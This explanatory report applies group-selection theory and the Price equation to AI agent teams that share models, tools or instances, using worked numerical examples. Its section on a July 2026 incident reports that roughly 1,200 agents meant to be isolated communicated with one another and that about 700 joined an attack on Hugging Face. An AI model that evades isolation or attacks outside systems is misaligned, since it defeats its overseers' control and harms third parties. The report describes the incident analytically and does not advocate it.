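# Group Fitness When AI Teams Share Members

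## What is group fitness, and where does it assume that each member has one group?

Group fitness measures how successfully a group leaves descendants. Biologists use it for herds, hives and colonies, mainly to work out whether natural selection can favour a trait that helps the group but harms the individuals that carry it. The same question comes up for teams of AI agents, because companies copy the systems that do well and retire the rest.

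Suppose ten companies build competing products on the same coding model, a set of trained weights that writes software, and we want to know which product is the fittest. For ten herds of deer, we could answer by counting fawns, because each deer lives in one herd and its fawns count toward that herd. But the coding model is part of all ten products at once. Its developer decides whether to train a successor based on the revenue from all of them, so it is far from clear which product that successor should count toward. The standard theory of group selection rules out this situation at the start, in a step that is easy to miss.

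### Fitness and selection

Selection occurs when entities vary in a trait, the trait is correlated with how many descendants they leave, and the descendants resemble their parents. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, summarize these conditions as heritable variation in fitness. Fitness is an entity's success in leaving copies or descendants over a stated period, and fitness rankings can change with the period chosen. For example, a product that triples its users in spring and shuts down in autumn is fit over three months but unfit over twelve.

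Measuring fitness in AI also requires deciding what counts as a descendant. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats one cycle of training and deployment, a few months to a year, as a generation, and counts the units that carry over into the next cycle as offspring. Each unit is a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a large model counts as several units and population size measures compute rather than the number of deployed models. Counting customers or released versions instead could produce a different ranking from the same facts. A table in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses a looser notion of fitness, pairing reproductive fitness in biology with performance in AI systems. The pairing works as long as better systems get copied more, but a model can top a benchmark and still have low fitness because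 few people use it.

People do much of the selecting among AI models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists developers, consumers and regulators, whose choices determine which models spread and which disappear. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that this will be true at least at first, because humans allocate compute and so decide which lineages grow. That makes AI evolution look more like plant breeding than evolution in the wild, though fitness is counted the same way in both.

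### Two ways to count a group's success

Multilevel selection is selection in a population divided into groups, where both the members and the groups can differ in fitness. Since the 1980s, biologists and philosophers have distinguished two ways to measure a group's fitness. In multilevel selection of the first kind (MLS1), it is the total or average fitness of the group's members. In the second kind (MLS2), it is the number of offspring groups the group leaves. A beehive has high MLS1 fitness if it raises many bees, and high MLS2 fitness if it sends out many swarms.

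*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI case of the first kind. Three language models wrote strategies for games in which each player gains by free-riding on the others. Half of the strategies came from prompts asking for "Collective" behaviour and half from "Selfish" prompts. The simulation had a population of 512 users, each with one assistant, and let users copy the model and attitude of peers whose assistants earned more. Groups had no offspring of their own. A good group mattered only because its members earned more and other users then copied them.

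In groups of four, Collective assistants settled at 40% of the population in a public goods game, 56% in a game about a shared resource, and 18% in a game where a disaster strikes unless enough players contribute. In groups of 64, these shares fell to 11%, 19% and 9%. Willis and colleagues say group selection probably explains the better results in small groups. Some groups of four consist entirely of Collective assistants by chance, and those groups do very well.

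For the second kind, suppose a firm sets up a planner, a coder and a tester as a team. Whenever the team does well for one client, the firm copies the whole arrangement for another. The team's fitness is the number of these copies, whether each one runs three instances (running copies of a model, each with its own context and memory) or three hundred.

The two counts usually agree but can differ. *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation* (Bourrat, 2023) gives an example with two types of group. A group of the first type always leaves two offspring groups, which together have three times as many members as the parent. A group of the second type leaves three offspring groups, which together have only twice as many members as the parent. The first type is therefore fitter by the count of members but less fit by the count of groups. This pattern can't continue indefinitely,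 because the first type's groups grow by half each generation while the second type's shrink by a third, and size must eventually affect survival.

That is why Bourrat doubts that MLS1 and MLS2 are two separate processes. The philosopher Samir Okasha had argued that they are causally distinct, and that selection shifted from the first to the second when single cells evolved into many-celled bodies. In the green algae that biologists use to study this shift, a group's fitness counted in cells starts out equal to its fitness counted in colonies, then becomes only proportional to it, and on Okasha's account ends up independent of it. Bourrat replies that a group made up only of its members can't succeed in the long run while they fail. If the two counts seem unconnected, the observer either doesn't know the connection or has measured them in different environments.

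The reply is strong for algae but weaker for software products, because it covers only groups made up entirely of their members, and a product also has a price, a brand and a sales department. Two products could run identical sets of agents and produce very different numbers of spin-offs. So the choice between the two counts still matters for AI, and anyone who describes a team as fit has to say which count they mean.

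### The Price equation

To separate what selection does between groups from what it does inside them, biologists mostly start from an identity that George Price published in 1970. In its simplest form it reads:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a member's trait value and w is its fitness. A bar marks an average over the whole population, so w̄ is mean fitness and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and trait, is the average product of each member's deviations from mean fitness and from the mean trait value. It is positive when members with more of the trait leave more offspring. In the last term, Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and its offspring's, and E is again an average. That term is zero if copies are exact, as copies of a model's weights normally are. Retraining or fine-tuning between generations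 would make it nonzero.

The equation is bookkeeping, so it predicts nothing by itself, but it holds for any population where we can tell who descends from whom. This is why it applies so easily to AI.

The step to two levels uses the equation twice. First treat whole teams as the entities. Let Zᵢ be the average trait in team number i and Wᵢ the average fitness of its members, which makes this an MLS1 count. Then the change in the population comes from Covᵢ(Wᵢ, Zᵢ), plus the average of Wᵢ ΔZᵢ, where ΔZᵢ is the change in team i's own average. But a team's average changes for a reason: some of its members leave more copies than others. So apply the equation again inside each team, to member number j of team i, with trait zᵢⱼ and fitness wᵢⱼ. With exact copying, Wᵢ ΔZᵢ is just the covariance of fitness and trait among that team's members. Put this back into the first equation and the result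 is:

w̄ Δz̄ = Covᵢ(Wᵢ, Zᵢ) + Eᵢ[Covⱼ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)]

The first term is the between-group part, which is positive if teams with more of the trait have higher average fitness. The second is the within-group part, which averages what happens inside each team. If teams differed in size, each would have to be weighted by its size. *The Price equation program* (2018) credits this reading to Price's 1972 paper and W. D. Hamilton's 1975 paper. In *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, Wade (1985) used the split to show how four kinds of model, developed under different names, relate to one another.

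### Two teams of four

Suppose there are eight agents in two separate teams of four. Some agents are helpers: they spend effort on things the whole team can use, such as clear notes or shared tests. Helpers have trait 1 and the others have trait 0. Team A has three helpers and Team B has one. An agent's fitness is

w = 2 + 8p − z

where p is the share of helpers in its team and z is its own trait. Everybody gains from working among helpers, and each helper pays 1 for helping.

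| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of helpers at the start | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Fitness of a helper | 7 | 3 |
| Fitness of a non-helper | 8 | 4 |
| Average fitness of the team | 7.25 | 3.75 |
| Copies left by the team | 29, of which 21 helpers | 15, of which 3 helpers |
| Share of helpers afterwards | about 0.724 | 0.20 |

The share of helpers falls in both teams, from 75% to about 72% in Team A and from 25% to 20% in Team B. Yet it rises in the whole population, from 50% to 54.5% (24 of 44 agents), because Team A, which has a higher share of helpers, grows faster.

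The Price equation measures the two effects. Mean fitness is 5.5 and the mean trait is 0.5. Team A is 1.75 above the mean in fitness and 0.25 above it in trait, and Team B is below by the same amounts. The product of these two differences is 0.4375 for each team, so the between-team part is +0.4375. The covariance of fitness and trait inside each team is −0.1875, which is the within-team part. The two parts sum to +0.25. Dividing this by the mean fitness of 5.5 gives a rise of about 0.045 in the helpers' share, from 0.50 to 0.545, which matches the direct count.

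If the same eight agents are regrouped so that each team has two helpers, the fitness rule and the mean of 5.5 stay the same. But the teams are now alike, so the between part is zero, and the within part is −0.25. The helpers' share falls from 0.50 to about 0.455, so changing only who works with whom has reversed the direction of selection.

Lo and Zhao reach a similar result in their model of competing AI lineages, in which some systems spend part of their resources on serving people. If people reward helpful and unhelpful systems equally, selection favours no helpfulness at all, however much good it does, because every lineage shares the benefit but only the helpful ones spend resources to produce it. Selection can favour producing a benefit only if those who produce it, or their group, receive more of it than others do.

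Team size matters for the same reason. In the public goods game of Willis and colleagues, a player earns 1 + 2p − z in each round, which has the same form as the rule above but with weaker benefits. If half the population always cooperates, the other half never does, and groups form at random, the between part cancels a third of the within part in groups of four and one sixty-third of it in groups of 64. Large random groups have similar shares of cooperators, so selection between them has little effect.

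The sum also suggests some caution about the headline result, because even in groups of four the within-group part would outweigh the between-group part. Plain cooperators should therefore still decline, only more slowly. The strategies in the simulation were more complicated than plain cooperation, since many cooperated only when others had. Selection was also moderate, and mutation kept bringing back lost attitudes. Willis and colleagues report that their results are sensitive to the strength of selection, although larger groups did worse throughout.

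### What the split is good for

A study of AI collectives needs some measure of group fitness because the total alone hides a conflict. In the first example, helping benefits teams but always lowers an agent's score by 1 relative to its teammates. A reader who saw only the total, +0.25, would conclude that helping is beneficial and miss the second effect. A company that keeps its best teams and copies them whole is working with the between part. If the company instead ranks all eight agents by their own scores and keeps the top one, it will pick the non-helper on Team A, which scores 8 and is the only agent on that team that doesn't help the others. Whether selection favours what is good for a team or what is good for its parts depends on which method the company uses, and we can't even ask which it favours without a measure of fitness for teams.

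The first of two cautions is that helpful teams can spread without acquiring any new mechanism for staying helpful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) separates the question of which entities selection acts on from the question of which entities end up with adaptations, meaning features that selection has built up over time. For example, when soot darkened the trees in industrial England, dark moths became common without selection building any new feature in them.

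The between part can also be positive when groups do nothing. Shelton and Michod describe deer that an observer has sorted into arbitrary herds. Fast deer survive better, so herds that happen to contain many fast deer do better too, and the between part of the Price equation is positive even though only each deer's own speed matters. Biologists call such herds pseudo-groups. The eight agents above form pseudo-groups if they stay in their original teams but fitness is 5 + z, so that the trait benefits only its carrier. The total is again +0.25, and the equation assigns a quarter of it, 0.0625, to selection between teams, although the teams have no effect on anyone. A dashboard that groups agents by product could easily produce the same error. One remedy is to count individuals as a group only if they affect one another's fitness, which is roughly what biologists mean by a trait group.

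### Where each member gets one group

All of these sums assume a partition, meaning that every member of the population belongs to exactly one group. Bourrat states this condition explicitly when he sets up his equations, for particles "nested in m non-overlapping collectives". Other treatments imply it through their notation, because the label ij gives every member a single team number, i.

The equation relies on the partition when it moves from members to teams. The left-hand side, w̄ Δz̄, covers the eight agents, and the between part uses two team averages. For both to describe the same population, the average of the team averages has to equal the average over all the agents. It does because each agent counts toward exactly one team's average. The 44 copies in the population are the 29 from Team A plus the 15 from Team B. If an agent served on both teams, it would count toward both averages,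 and the sum would include its copies twice.

Sharing members doesn't cause this problem if nobody needs a fitness for the groups. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, each assistant plays four games per generation, in groups that the program draws afresh, and its fitness is the sum of what it earned in all of them. That sum is well defined however many groups the assistant has been in, because it is a property of the assistant. But answering a question like the one about the ten products requires a fitness for each group. The two-level equation then needs one value of i for the coding model, which has ten possible values.

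## When one model runs in many teams, is it one member or many?

The coding model behind the ten products has ten possible team numbers only if we count it as one member. We could instead count each running copy as a member. Each product starts its own copies, and a copy fixing a bug for one product does nothing for the other nine. Every member then belongs to a single team, and the two-level Price equation works as before.

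That simple solution sometimes works, depending on what the teams share. A set of weights, a tool and a running assistant with a memory behave quite differently when two teams rely on them.

### Four ways to share a member

Sharing weights is the most familiar case. Ten products send requests to the same trained model, and each request runs in an instance with its own context and no access to what the other instances are working on.

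Teams can also share a tool. If the agents of five products all search code through one company's server, the five teams depend on a single running program. They share only a design if each team downloads the search program and runs it on its own machine.

A long-lived instance can work for several teams too. For example, a company assistant with one memory might answer the sales team in one window and the lawyers in another. Anything it stores while helping with a sale can affect what it tells the lawyers.

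An instance can also move between teams. A reviewing agent might work on a payments product on Monday and a search product on Tuesday, keeping its notes. It belongs to one team on each day but two over the week. A shared member belongs to two or more groups during the same period, so whether the reviewer counts as shared depends on the period over which we measure fitness.

It can be hard to say where one agent ends. *How to Count AIs*, a law article about establishing which AI caused a harm, notes that a "single" agent is often a group of instances based on several models. A customer-service agent might pass easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large one. That agent is both a member of its team and a small team itself, and its models may also work in other teams.

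### How common is it?

The best evidence on weights covers well-known commercial products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 widely used agent products as of the end of 2025, based on public documents and correspondence with developers. Twelve were chat applications, five controlled a browser or a device, and thirteen automated work inside businesses. Nearly all relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Apart from those three companies, only Chinese developers ran models of their own.

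We can't tell from this how many products share one set of weights. A family contains models of different sizes and ages, so two products that both run on Claude may use different weights. Nine of the 30 products also let customers choose among providers, so one product can run on several models at once. And the index leaves out small products, because it includes only agents that attracted a lot of public interest or came from a large or prominent developer. Still, with three families behind nearly 30 products, many of them probably share weights.

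Sharing looks different among open models, which anyone can download and which people often modify. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models for others to use, to trace which ones came from which. One model from IBM's Granite series has 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Five of its eighteen direct children are fine-tuned versions, which someone has trained further for a particular purpose. The rest are quantized versions, which store the weights at lower precision so that they run on smaller machines. Two products built on different branches of this family tree share an ancestor but run different weights.

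Most of the measurements of tools concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents use outside software. A program called an MCP server offers the agent one or more tools, such as one for searching a database or clicking through a website. Twenty of the 30 products in the index support MCP. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Servers published by registered companies, such as Microsoft's server for controlling a browser, provided less than 5% of the tools but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

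The 14 million downloads mostly measure copying rather than overlap, because each download can put another copy of the server on somebody's machine. Stein warns that the figure counts installations, not how often agents call a tool, and that it covers only 3,854 of the servers. A team that sets up a fresh virtual machine for every job can download the same server many times. A server that one company hosts for everybody needs no download, so the figure leaves out the clearest cases of sharing.

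In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) analysed 8,060 servers and 341 clients, a client being the part of an AI application that connects to a server. About 57% of the clients used a connection method designed for servers elsewhere on the network, and 38% used the one for programs on the same machine. This is only a hint about hosted servers, because developers can also use the network method on their own computers. Four in five clients could connect to only one server, so any overlap probably came mostly from many clients sharing a server, with few clients connected to several.

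Catalogues of servers also overstate how many are in use. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), researchers tried to connect to 400 servers drawn at random from a registry of 24,135, all of the type that users run for themselves. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages, and 37.5% never started. The researchers found no near-duplicate tool descriptions by different authors in the sample, which suggests that the tools are fairly distinct. Two teams whose agents use tools with matching descriptions are therefore probably running copies of the same server.

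Nobody outside the companies involved can tell how often a long-lived instance serves several teams, or how often instances change teams. Public registries list models and tools but not running instances, and companies do not publish their records of which agent worked for whom.

### Counting instances or counting weights

We can see what depends on the choice by returning to the eight agents in two teams of four, where Team A had three helpers and Team B had one. Suppose all four helpers are instances of one model, M, and the four non-helpers are instances of another, N.

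If each instance counts as a member, there are eight members, each on one team. The earlier calculation still applies, with a positive between-team part, a negative within-team part and a total of +0.25.

If we count weights as the members, the population has two members, M and N. M's four instances leave 24 copies in total, or 6 each, and N's four leave 20, or 5 each. Mean fitness is 5.5, as before. M is 0.5 above the mean in both fitness and trait, and N is below by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore +0.25, which equals the total from the other count.

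Counting weights and counting instances give the same rate of spread for M, but counting weights doesn't show how the teams affected it. M and N are both in Team A and both in Team B. If we list both as members of each team and give each its overall fitness, both teams have an average fitness of 5.5 and an average trait of 0.5. The between-team part is then zero and the within-team part is +0.25, which wrongly implies that helping raises a member's fitness relative to its teammates. The error comes from taking fitness from the weights and membership from the instances. In both teams the helpers had a fitness 1 lower than their teammates, and M spread only because most of its instances were in the better team.

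Counting instances avoids this error, but the instances are still related. Ten copies of a model in ten teams are clones in separate groups, like identical twins who play for different clubs. Biologists measure relatedness on a scale where clones score 1 and full siblings usually score one half, so copies of a model are as closely related as two members can be.

If M's instance in Team A writes documentation that M's instance in Team B uses, it may help a rival team, but the benefit still goes to the same weights. If every team runs only M, traits that come from the weights don't vary between members, so both parts of the Price equation are zero for those traits. Selection can still act on differences between the teams, but only in things other than the weights, such as their instructions, tools or stored memories.

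Clones tend to fail together, so clonal relatedness is easy to mistake for overlap. If M handles dates badly, every team that runs M will have trouble with dates, perhaps at the same time. Stein describes the risk similarly, as an alignment failure in a widely used model reaching every agent built on it. But identical twins who are both allergic to nuts are still two people. We can test whether two teams share a member by asking whether an event that affects the member in one team changes it in the other. Shutting down the instance in Team A leaves the one in Team B running, so the instances are separate, although both change at once if the developer replaces the weights.

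Some of the problems Staufer and colleagues see in the dependence on three model families are of the second sort. A price rise or an outage at a model's provider would affect many products at once, even if they sent the model completely different work.

Shared memory can connect two teams even if we count each instance of a model as a separate member. Suppose that M's instances in Teams A and B read from and write to the same store of notes. The instance in Team A records that a certain test is unreliable, and the next day the instance in Team B skips that test. Each instance has its own context and team, yet what happened in Team A has changed behaviour in Team B. The store belongs to both teams however we count the model. The same is true of a hosted tool that both teams use, because they depend on one running program.

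| What the teams share | If each running copy is a member | If the weights or program are one member |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, run in separate instances | No overlap, but the instances are clonal relatives | Overlap |
| A tool that each team installs for itself | No overlap, but the installed copies are clones | Overlap |
| One hosted tool or one memory store | Overlap | Overlap |
| One long-lived instance | Overlap | Overlap |
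| An instance that moves between teams | Overlap if the period includes a move | Overlap if the period includes a move, or if other teams run copies |

### Twelve hundred agents in July 2026

Even if we count each instance as a member, we still have to know which groups it belongs to, and the official list may be wrong, as an incident at OpenAI shows. OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation, although in some runs an agent may delegate work to others. Officially, then, most agents are each in a group of one.

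METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, investigated what happened in July with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Each agent ran in its own closed-off computing environment, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which covers 7 to 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined in an attack on Hugging Face.

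Each of those 700 instances belonged to two groups at once, the run OpenAI had assigned it to and the group carrying out the attack. The other 500 or so were in contact with the rest but stayed out of the attack. An analyst who grouped the instances by OpenAI's assignments would have counted 1,200 separate agents and missed the group that attacked. Biologists' idea of a trait group works better here because it ignores the official labels.

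Counting weights would have hidden the group in a different way. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal research prototype primarily drove the incident, so most of the 1,200 agents were probably copies of it. If so, some agents with the same weights joined the group and others didn't. The difference must have come from each agent's situation and context, and a count with one entry for the whole model couldn't record it.

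### Aphids, aspens and conversations

Biologists faced a version of this problem long before language models. Many dandelions set seed without fertilization, and aphids spend much of the year producing daughters without mating, so the offspring are genetic copies of the mother. In a 1977 paper, the ecologist Daniel Janzen argued that for evolutionary purposes the individual is the whole clone. On this view, a clone of dandelions is a single large plant scattered over the landscape, and the birth of a new aphid is growth of the clone rather than reproduction.

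If we apply Janzen's view to AI, the member is the model's weights. Starting another thousand instances of a model would enlarge an existing individual, and only a new model would be its offspring. Lo and Zhao instead count compute units, so a model that runs in more copies has more offspring. A popular model that never leads to a successor is therefore very fit by their measure but has no offspring by Janzen's.

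Janzen's view suits models better than it suits dandelions in one respect, because copies of a model's weights are normally exact. Living clones pick up mutations as they spread, so their parts slowly diverge and can compete with one another. But the view suits models less well in another respect, because two instances of the same model can have very different contexts and memories. The July agents suggest how much these differences can matter.

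Jan Kulveit's 2025 essay *The Pando Problem* takes its name from another clone, a grove of about 47,000 aspen trunks in Utah that grow from one root system. Kulveit is concerned that AI safety researchers talk about systems that scheme or protect their goals without saying what that "something" is. The question hardly arises with people, because a person's body and mind are always in the same place. When we read that the mountaineer Reinhold Messner climbed Everest, we don't ask which of the two got there. But an AI's weights may be on a thousand machines while a particular memory exists in only one place.

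In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers gives a more definite answer to a narrower question. He argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to a thread of memory, such as one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the copy on a particular piece of hardware. Chalmers compares this to the TV series *Severance*, in which office workers have one set of memories at work and another at home. One body hosts two threads, and on his view we should count the threads.

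That is close to counting instances. On this view, if the company assistant that serves sales and legal has one continuous memory across both departments, they are talking to the same entity and therefore share a member. If the assistant keeps a separate memory for each department, there are two entities, even if they use the same weights and hardware.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account covers the mechanics of the interaction but omits phenomenology, the question of what experience, if any, is involved. The objection may be fair to Chalmers, but it matters little here, because fitness depends on what leaves copies, and we can observe copying without settling what a conversation is like from the inside. A bigger difficulty is that the thing we talk to need not be the thing that leaves descendants, since most conversations end without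 leaving any.

### What people copy, retire and replace

One way to decide whether a model is one member or many is to look at what people handle as a unit. If they always keep or drop the model in all its teams at once, it counts as one member for that decision.

By this test, the weights of a closed model are a single member. The company that owns them decides when to release, replace or retire them, and each decision affects every team that uses them. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it even for its own researchers. It did not assess the agents individually. Copies that had stayed out of the attack were deactivated along with copies that had joined it, so selection in this case acted on the weights.

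Open models are different because once thousands of people have downloaded one, its developer can stop distributing it but can't delete their copies. Each owner decides separately whether to keep, alter or delete their copy. The copies are then like aphids from one clone living on many bushes, and it makes more sense to count each copy as a member than to count the model once.

Many of those copies also change. Laufer and colleagues found that the listed task differs between parent and child in 23% of the cases they examined, and the licence in 15%. They also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Developers therefore seem to be altering models in similar directions, since random changes would usually leave each child closer to its parent than to its sibling. The study compared the models' descriptions, not their weights,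 so it can't show that the models behave alike. But it is still a good reason not to treat a whole family of open models as one member.

Some models also can't be assigned to a single family. Developers sometimes merge two models into a new one, which then belongs to both parents' families. Merges are still rare on Hugging Face compared with other ways of deriving a model. If they become popular, Laufer and colleagues expect that nearly all models could end up connected in a single network. Using families as the groups would then produce either one enormous group or many overlapping ones.

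For tools, the difference between hosted and installed servers has much the same effect as the difference between closed and open weights. When the operator of a hosted server releases a new version, it can replace the old one for every team at once. With installed copies, each team can update when it likes, so several versions can be in use at the same time. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents cope when their tools change, draws on 515 servers with 9,273 past versions, or about 18 per server. Those servers have offered 6,436 distinct tools, an average of about twelve each. Developers publish each server as a package, so a useful tool can disappear because of a decision about the other tools in it. In that case, the member is a version of the server rather than the individual tool.

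Instances are a less obvious choice of member than they first seem, because an ordinary instance ends when its task is done, and whatever it picked up in its context is lost. The "copies" that the eight agents left were new instances of the same weights, started because the earlier ones had done well. An instance leaves descendants of its own only if someone saves its context or memory and starts others from it. A company that did this with its best-performing assistant would be selecting threads in Chalmers's sense, and two assistants with the same weights could then have very different fitness.

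People often copy something between a bare set of weights and a single running instance. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users copied a model and an attitude together, so the unit was a set of weights with a type of instruction attached. A firm that reproduces a successful team of planner, coder and tester does something similar on a larger scale, copying the roles, instructions and choice of models, then starting new instances to fill the roles.

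Whether a coding model used in ten products counts as one member or many depends on whose decision we want to explain. A product manager who compares the assistants inside one product and keeps the saved memory of the best is choosing among instances that each have one team. A developer who looks at the revenue from all ten products to decide whether to train a successor is making a decision about the weights. For that decision, the model is one member of ten groups, however many instances it has.

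## How does biology count fitness when groups keep forming and dissolving?

Many AI teams don't last long enough to have descendants. A company might assemble four agents for a job, disband them that afternoon and put each one on a different team the next day. Many animals also live in temporary groups. Caterpillars on the same plant compete for a few weeks, then fly off as butterflies and lay their eggs elsewhere in the field, so the group is gone before the next generation hatches.

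The standard model for groups like these comes from the biologist David Sloan Wilson. *A theory of group selection* (Wilson, 1975) calls them trait groups, sets of organisms that feed, compete or mate together in an area smaller than the one over which the whole population mixes. Wilson's doctoral thesis of the same title (Wilson, 1976), which reprints the paper, explains that most earlier models had isolated groups that exchanged few migrants, and that traits that helped the group prevailed only when selfish groups died out. Biologists mostly agreed that nature rarely meets those conditions, and Wilson's model requires neither isolation nor extinction.

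### One round of the model

In each round, individuals sort into groups, and their interactions there affect how many offspring each one leaves. The groups then dissolve, all the offspring mix in one pool, and new groups form from it.

The first example had two teams of four. Team A, with three helpers, leaves 29 copies, of which 21 are helpers. Team B, with one helper, leaves 15, of which 3 are helpers. Each team's fitness is its total number of copies, or the average per member, measured before the copies mix. Then all 44 copies go into the pool and both teams dissolve. The pool is large enough for eleven new teams, none of which is the offspring of Team A or Team B.

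The two-level Price equation works for short-lived groups because it only requires each agent to belong to one team during a round. In the next round, we record each agent's new team and recalculate. This is an MLS1 count because a team's success is the success of its members.

Mixing also changes the outcome. If the two teams stayed apart forever, the share of helpers would keep falling in both. In Team A, it would fall from 75% to 72%, then to about 70%, and eventually almost to zero. With mixing, the new teams are drawn from a pool that is 54.5% helpers. If the teams form at random in a large population, the overall share of helpers rises to about 59% in the next round and 63% in the one after, even though helpers do worse than non-helpers in every team that contains both.

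This is reliable only in a large population. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the original eight agents for Team A, 36 put two helpers in each team, and helping then declines. Over hundreds of teams, this kind of luck averages out.

### When does helping spread?

The fitness rule in our example was 2 + 8p − z, where p is the share of helpers in the team and z is the fitness an agent loses by helping, which is 0 for agents that don't help. In a team of four, each helper adds 8/4 = 2 to the fitness of every member, including itself. An agent's fitness in such a team is therefore 2, plus 2 for every helper in the team, minus z.

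Let D be the number of helpers in the average helper's team, counting the helper itself, minus the number in the average non-helper's team. If helping lowers the helper's own fitness by c, the average fitness of helpers is 2D − c higher than that of non-helpers. So helping spreads if 2D is greater than c, and the way teams form affects this only by changing D.

When teams form at random in a large population, D is 1. Everybody draws three teammates from the same pool, so helpers and non-helpers have equally good teammates on average. The only difference is that a helper's team also contains the helper. A helper that gives up 1 to help gets 2 back from its own effort, a net gain of 1, so helping spreads even though nobody has arranged for helpers to meet.

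The original two teams fit this pattern exactly. The average helper was in a team with 2.5 helpers and the average non-helper was in a team with 1.5, so D was 1. The rise from 50% to 54.5% was no more than we should expect from chance.

If helpers give up 3 instead, each still gets back only 2 and ends up 1 behind. Helping then spreads only if D is above 1.5, so helpers must meet each other more often than they would by chance. The table shows the helpers' share after one round, starting from 50%, for four ways of forming teams.

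| How the teams form | D | Helpers afterwards if helping costs 1 | Helpers afterwards if helping costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two helpers in every team | 0 | 45.5% | 33.3% |
| At random | 1 | 54.5% | 44.4% |
| Two agents picked at random, then two copies of each | 2 | 63.6% | 55.6% |
| Helpers and non-helpers in separate teams | 4 | 81.8% | 77.8% |

The third row adapts Wilson's example of female insects that settle at random and lay their eggs in batches. The larvae mix freely within each group, but a larva with the helping trait is likely to have siblings nearby that share it. Batches of ten eggs would raise D from 1 to 10. A company gets the same effect whenever it puts several copies of the same agent on a team.

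The first and last rows are the two extremes. When every team has the same mix, a trait spreads only if it gives its carrier an advantage over teammates, which is the traditional view of individual selection. When helpers and non-helpers are completely separate, a trait spreads whenever it raises the team's total. Wilson argued that natural populations lie between these extremes, so it makes little sense to ask whether selection acts only on individuals or only on groups.

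### Weak and strong altruism

Wilson later called altruism weak if helpers do worse than their teammates but better than if they had not helped, and strong if they would have done better by not helping. In our example, helping is weak altruism at a cost of 1 and strong altruism at a cost of 3. *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism* notes that weak altruism can spread when groups form at random, but strong altruism can spread only if helpers benefit other helpers more often than they would by chance.

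Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, compare what you would score by helping and by not helping if you were the last to join a team whose other three members were fixed. When helping costs 1 and the others are all non-helpers, you score 3 by helping and 2 by not helping. At the same cost, if the others are all helpers, you score 9 by helping and 8 by not helping. Helping is the better choice whoever the others are, so when groups form at random, helpers eventually take over. If the cost is 3, helping is always the worse choice and helpers disappear. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith prove both results, which they credit to Matessi and Jayakar.

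Some strategies, such as tit-for-tat, are neither weak nor strong. Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move. In a long series of games, it does badly if nearly everyone else always defects, but well once enough others play it too. Many strategies in the simulation by Willis and colleagues also cooperated only when others had, so they may be neither weak nor strong as well.

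The same act can also change from weak to strong altruism as a team grows. In a team of nine, a helper's share of the benefit it creates is 8/9, which no longer covers a cost of 1. In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues used, a cooperator gets back only 2/4 = 0.5 of what it contributes, even in a group of four. Plain cooperation there is strong altruism, which explains why it declined in random groups in our earlier calculation.

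It also matters whether helpers benefit from their own work. *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance*, a paper on microbes, separates traits that benefit the whole group from traits that benefit only the others. An agent that writes shared tests can run them on its own code, so writing them could be weak altruism. An agent that reviews its teammates' code gets no direct benefit, so reviewing is always strong altruism if it lowers the agent's own fitness at all.

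Some biologists wouldn't call the weak kind altruism. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* points out that it doesn't count as altruism in kin selection theory, because the helper gains directly. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith mention that Alan Grafen preferred to call it "self-interested refusal to be spiteful". A company building teams can ignore the label, but it needs to know which kind of help it wants, because random teams are enough for the weak kind.

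Lean and Jones claim in *The Evolution of Multispecies Populations* that trait-group selection can support only weak altruism, because mixing evens out the groups. That is true if agents join teams from the pool one by one at random. But in the third row of the table, strong altruism spreads even though the pool starts fully mixed, because the teams consist of pairs of copies.

A parasitic worm may be a natural example. Its larvae multiply inside a snail, and an ant then swallows a batch of them. One larva invades the ant's brain and dies, but it makes the ant climb to the tips of grass blades, where a sheep or cow is more likely to eat the ant and take in the other larvae. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith built a simplified model in which three worms each double inside the snail. This doubling lets self-sacrificing worms invade a selfish population, although they never take it over completely.

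### A different group for each trait

So far this report has taken the teams as given. In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, the philosopher Elliott Sober and Wilson identify a group as a set of individuals that "influence each other's fitness with respect to a certain ..." and don't influence the fitness of anyone outside it (quoted in Gildenhuys, *The Evolution of Altruism*, 2003). Membership therefore depends on who affects whose fitness, not on an organization chart or physical distance.

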